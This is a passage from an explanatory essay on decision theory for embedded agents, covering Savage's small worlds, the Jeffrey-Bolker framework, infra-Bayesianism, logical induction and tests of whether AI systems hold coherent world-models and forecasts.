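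Demski linked his argument to Savage's small worlds in a reply to a comment on his post. He granted that an agent can easily handle a small world if it can assign values "from outside the problem". But he wanted an account of how to extend a small world that proves inadequate, and of how the small worlds used for related decisions should fit together. He thought the result would look much like the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, though he said that framework still needs an explanation of where its information about value comes from.

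Kosoy makes a similar criticism more forcefully in her review. She agrees with Demski that an agent should not have to redefine its preferences whenever its understanding of physics improves, a problem known as an ontological crisis. But she thinks the framework only hints at a solution. It does not specify the language in which an agent builds its propositions or explain how observations should change their desirability, and nobody has proved that an agent using it would perform well. She also argues that agents can handle ontological crises without giving up utility functions. Demski hopes that a theory called logical induction will fill some of these gaps, but he accepts that it would still allow serious mistakes. For example, if waiting brings some benefit, an agent could believe every day that it will eventually press a button and never press it, and no easily found set of bets would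 exploit this belief.

### Richness and austerity

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein argue for the same framework on different grounds in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, posted in February 2025. They require an agent's decision model to meet two conditions, richness and austerity. A rich model includes every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, even about itself, and an austere one includes only events the agent thinks are possible.

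Savage's framework fails the test of richness because it assigns probabilities only to sets of states. An act is a function from states to consequences, so "I choose act f" is not a set of states and has no probability. This is awkward for an embedded agent, which needs to predict its own behaviour. The Jeffrey-Bolker framework assigns probabilities to propositions, including "I choose act f".

Savage's framework fails the test of austerity because its agent must rank every function from states to consequences. Savage's omelet example has two states, and its three available acts have six different consequences between them, so the cook must rank 36 functions. One of them produces a six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein give the example of an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it does not.

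Savage's own remedy for faulty small worlds is to describe consequences in more detail, which makes his third postulate more plausible but also creates more impossible acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the example of buying lemonade for the weekend. Lemonade is better in hot weather, so the consequence must be "I drink lemonade in hot weather" to have the same value in every state. But Savage's agent must then rank an act that delivers this consequence when the weather is cold. The Jeffrey-Bolker framework avoids the difficulty because "I drink lemonade in hot weather, and the weather is cold" is a contradiction, which the agent does not have to rank.

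A commenter under *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* replied that Savage's framework can be rich if one interprets its terms loosely. A state could be anything that combines with an action to produce a consequence, and need not literally be a state of the world. States might then include facts about the agent's own choices. But if "I choose act f" is part of a state, the framework would no longer be austere, because every other act must also have a consequence in that state, including acts the agent cannot perform while choosing f.

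Some philosophers reject richness because they think people cannot assign probabilities to acts while deciding whether to perform them. Elliott argues in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* that people can.

Austerity raises a worry about counterfactuals. Calculating a proposition's desirability involves dividing by its probability, so a proposition with probability zero has no desirability. An agent that is certain it will not take an action therefore cannot use the framework to evaluate that action. When a commenter asked about counterfactuals, one of the authors called the restriction a feature. He imagined someone who repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one containing $100 and the other nothing. If that person says "I should have entered the other room," the useful content may be a lesson about the next choice, even though the sentence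 sounds like a claim about a past that did not happen.

The commenter was more worried about one-off cases such as transparent Newcomb. In a common version, you can see into two boxes, one of which contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the other only if it predicted that you would take that box alone on finding it full. If you see that it is empty, austerity removes the proposition that it is full from your ranking. Yet what you would have done on finding it full determined whether it was empty. If the choice happens only once, you can't apply this lesson to a later one. Austerity is therefore a reasonable rule about which propositions an agent should rank now, but a doubtful one for an agent that plans its responses before it knows which situation it will face.

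### Two sets of beliefs for the same preferences

Savage's postulates determine a single probability for each event, but Bolker's usually allow more than one. Suppose the agent in the prize example already owns the prize, so that B1 and B2 themselves have desirabilities of 10 and 30. We can multiply the probability of every proposition by its desirability divided by 20, and replace each desirability U with 40 − 400/U. The new figures obey the partition rule and rank all propositions in the same order, as long as every original desirability exceeds some fixed positive number.

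| | Probability of B1 | Probability of B2 | Desirability of B1 | Desirability of B2 | Desirability of "B1 or B2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1/2 | 1/2 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| New figures | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 26.7 | 20 |

Someone who knew all of the agent's preferences could not tell whether it thought B1 and B2 equally likely or B2 three times as likely as B1. The new probabilities match those in Savage's misleading small world, because both calculations multiply a cell's probability by the prize's worth there relative to its average worth. An onlooker using Savage's framework can therefore infer the wrong probabilities, while one using the Jeffrey-Bolker framework cannot tell which of the two sets is the agent's. Broome notes that the ambiguity disappears if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

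This is a serious defect for economists who want to infer beliefs from choices alone. Joyce thinks it is a mistake to expect preferences to reveal everything a person believes, since a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still consider some events unlikely. He proves that the probabilities become unique once suitable axioms are added about which propositions the agent finds more probable. He also argues that Savage and others obtain unique probabilities from preferences only by assuming an implausibly large range of options, such as constant acts. His reply is persuasive for an agent whose beliefs can be studied directly, but it does not help an observer who sees only what the agent prefers.

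### The choice of a decision rule

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein stress that Jeffrey and Bolker's framework describes an agent's beliefs and preferences but does not settle how the agent should choose. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should perform the act with the highest desirability, while under causal decision theory it should consider only what the act would bring about.

An example discussed by Broome shows that the two rules can disagree. You and your twin separately choose whether to act nicely or nastily. If you both act nicely, you get 5 each, and if you both act nastily, you get 1 each. If only one of you acts nastily, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. You care only about your own payoff, but you and your twin think so alike that there is, say, a 90% chance you will make the same choice. Acting nicely then has a desirability of 4.5, and acting nastily has a desirability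 of 1.6. But your choice has no effect on your twin's, and whatever your twin does, you get more by acting nastily. The example is relevant to embedded agents because a large environment may contain copies of them.

Broome accepts that this may be a good objection to the framework as a theory of decision, but not as a theory of value. Learning that you were about to act nicely would be good news, since your twin would probably do the same. The framework measures how good that news would be, which is different from what you should do.

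Joyce, who favours causal decision theory, keeps the framework but changes the probabilities. The evidential rule uses the probability of each outcome given that you perform the act, whereas Joyce's causal rule uses the probability of each outcome on the supposition that you perform it, which leaves what you believe about your twin unchanged. Both versions satisfy the partition rule, so a causal decision theorist can also use coarse or fine descriptions without changing the answer.

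Not every causal theory has this property. Joyce argued that David Lewis's version fails for the small-world decisions people actually face. Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, responds to this objection with a variant of Lewis's theory, based on causal models, that is meant to apply to such decisions.

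## The case for keeping coarse models, and how coherent an AI's world-model can be

Jeffrey and Bolker's framework shows how to calculate with coarse propositions, but not where an agent's coarse descriptions should come from or how it should improve them. A third response to the small-worlds problem is to keep simplified models and study how an agent can choose among them, refine them and check them against experience.

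### Searching among small models

*The Bounded Bayesian* (Laskey, 2013) took this approach well before the alignment texts did. It dates from the early 1990s but only went online in 2013. It concerns programs that build a small decision model for each problem. Laskey asks what justifies using decision theory in a small world if the arguments for it assume a coherent grand world, and what theory should guide the part of the program that picks the models. Laskey uses the terms "small world" and "grand world" but does not cite Savage.

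Laskey's agent forecasts a series of events, such as whether each new patient has a certain disease, and finds out afterwards whether each event happened. Ideally it would average the forecasts of all the models on a finite list, weighted by probabilities that it updates with Bayes' rule. This mixture is its larger world, but the agent can't compute it because it can handle only two models at a time. It therefore forecasts with a current model and compares that model with another from the list. It scores each of the two models by multiplying the model's prior probability by the probability that the model assigned to everything observed so far, and keeps the model with the higher score.

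Laskey proves that if one of the models is correct and the agent keeps returning to every model on the list, its forecasts converge to the correct model's forecasts. An agent that trusts the mixture can also expect that, eventually, each forecast it makes will almost certainly be close to the mixture's. Laskey treats the mixture as what the agent would use if it could, without assuming that the agent really has beliefs about a grand world.

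The search requires a perfect memory, because the agent must test each new model on the whole record. Laskey also considers a forgetful agent that compares two models only on data from a trial period, and finds that it does not converge. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time, and the agent has two models, with equal priors, that give heads a probability of 75% and 25%. The agent picks the wrong model whenever a trial has more tails than heads. This happens in about 10% of five-flip trials and 0.3% of 25-flip trials, however many trials the agent has already run. Longer trials make mistakes rarer, but the agent then keeps a bad model for longer. Laskey suggests starting with short trials and gradually lengthening them.

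If no model on its list is correct, the agent with a perfect memory settles on the one with the lowest average predictive loss, provided one is better than the rest. It then forecasts well relative to the models on its list, but Savage's problem is also about values. Laskey's search would not have corrected the coarse agent's valuation of the bets in the prize example unless the agent was also forecasting the prize's worth.

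### Utility in coarse terms

In a comment on Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy suggested that an agent's utility function should apply to the world described in the terms of the agent's values, such as people. Microscopic physics is then a finer model of how the things in that description behave. An agent that cares about people already has some model of what a person is. Learning about quarks helps it predict what will happen to people, but it does not have to redefine what it wants.

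This would make Savage's agreement condition easy to meet, although Kosoy does not draw the connection. If utility depends only on the coarse description, each coarse consequence has the same value whatever the finer details are, so the factor k is 1 in every cell. But Savage doubted that anything in life has such a definite value, and Jones's convertible certainly doesn't. The coarse description would have to cover everything Jones ultimately cares about, which might make it very detailed.

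Kosoy conceded that human preferences are too complex for anyone to write out, and claimed only that some function of this kind exists. Demski was not sure that it does. People move between ways of describing the world, such as the economist's talk of individual utility and the hippie's talk of good and bad energy, and Demski thought reconciling the values in them might be endless philosophical work. Kosoy answered that human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and that an AI should learn how they change because no principle of rationality determines this.

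### Sets of probabilities

A coarse description leaves many details open, and an agent may have no good reason to give them any particular probabilities. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for such cases. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described it as a framework for reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) when realizability fails. A hypothesis in this framework can be a set of probability distributions. Kosoy explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that the agent chooses the option with the highest worst-case expected value over the set, as if an adversary were picking the distribution.

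For the fair coin that the Bayesian agent with two false hypotheses failed on, an infra-Bayesian agent can hold the single hypothesis that the chance of heads is between 25% and 75%, which is true. Under this hypothesis, a bet that pays a dollar on heads is worth at least 25 cents, so the agent correctly prefers it to a sure 10 cents. But the agent will always choose a sure 40 cents over the bet, even though the bet is really worth 50 cents.

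Demski raised a more dramatic version of this worry. If people reasoned this way from their everyday understanding of physics, they would fear that any experiment that created strange conditions might destroy the world, and would try to prevent it. Kosoy replied that the agent is not completely uncertain about everything microscopic. Its prior consists of more specific versions of the coarse belief, and it can learn which of them are true. Demski said this made sense.

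*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) contains a later result that supports the reply, although the paper does not present it that way. It studies an agent whose models each assign a set of distributions to every action. The environment can pick any distribution from the set, even in response to the agent's past actions. The agent's regret is how far its total reward falls short of the best that a true model guarantees. Several models can be true at once. For example, a fair coin fits both a model that puts the chance of heads between 25% and 75% and one that puts it between 45% and 55%. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on all its models will do about as well as the most optimistic true model guarantees, or better if the environment is not hostile.

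With the narrower hypothesis on its list, the agent in the coin example must therefore average at least about 45 cents per round in the long run. The sure payment is 40 cents, so the agent has to take the bet at least half the time. How much the agent loses by being cautious depends on how precise its true hypotheses are. At least one hypothesis on the list must still be true, so this approach still assumes a weaker form of realizability.

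Appel and Kosoy did not study how much computing their agents need. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a fast algorithm for one class of problems. In this class, the options form a ball in some number of dimensions, as do the possible outcomes, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link an option to its average outcome. Apart from logarithmic factors, the algorithm's regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, so playing a hundred times as many rounds divides the bound on average regret per round by about ten. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a weaker bound of T^(2/3), then improved it with help from the AI model GPT-6 Astra.

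The earlier version of the algorithm shows how an agent can plan for the worst case and still explore. The agent keeps a region of average outcomes that it regards as possible and picks the option with the best worst case within that region. If the average result of a block of rounds falls outside the region, the agent enlarges the region to include that result. Since the region starts small, the agent is optimistic about options it has not tried.

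However, small changes to the problem make it much harder. If the outcomes form a simplex (the many-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, the problem becomes NP-hard. This means that a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a huge class of problems that have no known fast algorithm. Even an agent that knew the true hypothesis could not then find its best option quickly. A coarse model can therefore be too difficult for an embedded agent to use, even if it is true.

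Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind, for simple repeated choices. It had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents when some of the uncertainty in the environment had no definite probabilities. It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, where the box that may hold a million dollars is closed. An ordinary Bayesian discards possible histories that an observation rules out, but this agent adds their value to its later calculations as a constant, so the plan that looked best beforehand does not look worse afterwards. The tests show that an agent can carry out the method, though only in very small worlds.

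### Coherence for agents that cannot compute everything

The usual betting standard of coherence is too strict for a limited agent. If the agent gives some digit of π a 50% chance of being 1, anyone who has calculated the digit can make a bet with it that is sure to win.

Logical induction, a theory by Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, relaxes the standard of coherence. It treats an agent's probabilities as prices for contracts that pay a dollar if a statement is true. The prices can be inconsistent for a while, but no trader using a strategy that is fast enough to compute can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An agent can therefore be wrong about a digit of π until someone has had time to compute it.

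Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to decisions. In one example, an agent chooses between a sure 0.6 and the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. If it can't predict such digits better than chance, it seems rational to take the 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues ask what a limited agent should learn over a long series of decisions, since they do not think any theory can specify the best use of its computing time on every single problem.

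Their agent estimates its reward in each round. It also considers a set of hypotheses, usually those that a computer can evaluate within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of what it promised.

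Suppose that in every round the agent chooses between a new distant digit of π and a known sure payment. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. It is always right, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high as the sure payment. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the agent cannot predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis will earn 1/2 on average, so the agent's estimate must also approach 1/2 or more. The first condition then requires the agent to earn that much. It can do so only by almost always taking the digit when the sure payment is below 1/2 and the payment when it is above 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a computationally limited agent can meet both conditions.

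They developed the theory for problems that are too hard to compute, but it also suggests a way to check a small world without a grand one. Suppose the coarse agent in the prize example faces the same bets many times, with the cell varying at random, and sees what the prize was worth each time. It values each bet at 10. A hypothesis that recommends the bet on B2 and promises 14 will exceed its promise, because that bet earns 15 on average. The agent must therefore raise its estimate to at least 14 and then earn that much, which requires betting on B2 at least nine times in ten. It doesn't need to know why the prize is worth more in B2. But this check works only for decisions that recur, so it wouldn't help Jones if he buys only one car.

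An agent may also think of possibilities it had never considered. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness*, such an agent adopts the prior it now thinks it should have started with and follows the policy that this prior supports. However, a rival can sometimes exploit the agent by drawing its attention to a new possibility. A 2026 reply to related work treats unawareness as an ordinary failure to compute, in which the agent had the relevant facts but had not put them together, like a chess player who overlooks that a knight is pinned.

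### What a capable agent must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals has learned a model of its environment. They also prove that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices.

They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and does not change over time. For every goal of up to n steps that the agent is given, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent does not have to satisfy Savage's postulates or any other axioms of rationality.

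The proof uses goals that offer the agent a choice. For example, a robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer. Which one it attempts is evidence of which is more likely to succeed. By setting many goals like this, an observer can estimate the probability p that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most about 0.105 when p is 1/2. With 5,001 steps, it is at most about 0.011. But for a rare event with p = 1/1,000, the error with 51 steps can be as large as 0.0067, more than six times p. That leaves room for a mistake as large as the one in the earlier lottery example. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that pursues only immediate results can act optimally without its choices revealing any of these probabilities.

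One experiment tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to reach goals of greater length n.

None of this applies to distinctions that the states leave out. If a state records only that the agent has the prize, the goals can only be about having it, and the extracted model could be perfect without including whether the prize is worth 10 or 30. If the missing details affect what happens next, the coarse states may also violate the assumption that only the current state matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends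 the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose at random. This extension allows for details hidden from the agent, but not for details missing from the description of the environment.

Richens and colleagues discuss Savage's representation theorem, which fits beliefs and utilities to an agent's preferences. They note that one can fit beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, so the fit does not show that the agent has learned anything about the world. They do not themselves apply their own theorem to small worlds.

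### Testing trained models

A trained AI system can predict well without having a single consistent world-model. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a way to test whether a system has learned a particular one. Researchers choose a world-model that the system might have learned, such as Newtonian mechanics for a system trained on planetary orbits. They repeatedly adapt the system to small artificial datasets that fit this world-model, and look at how it extrapolates from each. If it has learned Newtonian mechanics, its extrapolations should tend to follow Newton's laws. As with the theorem, the researchers supply the states, so the test cannot detect a distinction that their world-model lacks.

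Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested whether a language model's forecasts are consistent with each other, a test that requires no assumption about which world-model is right. They asked models for the probabilities of events constructed from stock-return data, then calculated the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against the answers.

Suppose a language model gives a stock a 60% chance of rising, a 30% chance of rising by more than 5%, and a 40% chance of rising by 5% or less. The last two should add up to 60%, but add up to 70%. Someone who can trade $1 contracts priced at these probabilities can buy one on any rise for 60 cents and sell one on each of the other two outcomes for a total of 70 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, leaving a sure profit of 10 cents.

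Andrews and Sarkar found substantial incoherence in the language model's forecasts, and found more when the events had richer logical connections. Adding irrelevant details to the question could increase the guaranteed profit from betting against the forecasts roughly tenfold. By the usual betting standard, then, the forecasts did not come from one consistent set of probabilities. One possible explanation, in Savage's terms, is that rewording a question leads the model to use a different small world, but the experiment did not test this.

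Limited computing power is a weak excuse here, because linear programming, a fast and standard technique, was enough to find the bets. Still, the results do not show that language models violate logical induction or bounded inductive rationality, which concern what an agent learns in the long run and allow any number of early mistakes. The results also do not conflict with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because an agent's choices can contain accurate information about its environment even if the agent gives inconsistent probabilities when asked.

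Passing such a test would not show that a system's small world was adequate either. The coarse agent in the prize example would pass, since its probabilities for the two cells add up to 1, but it would still misjudge both bets.
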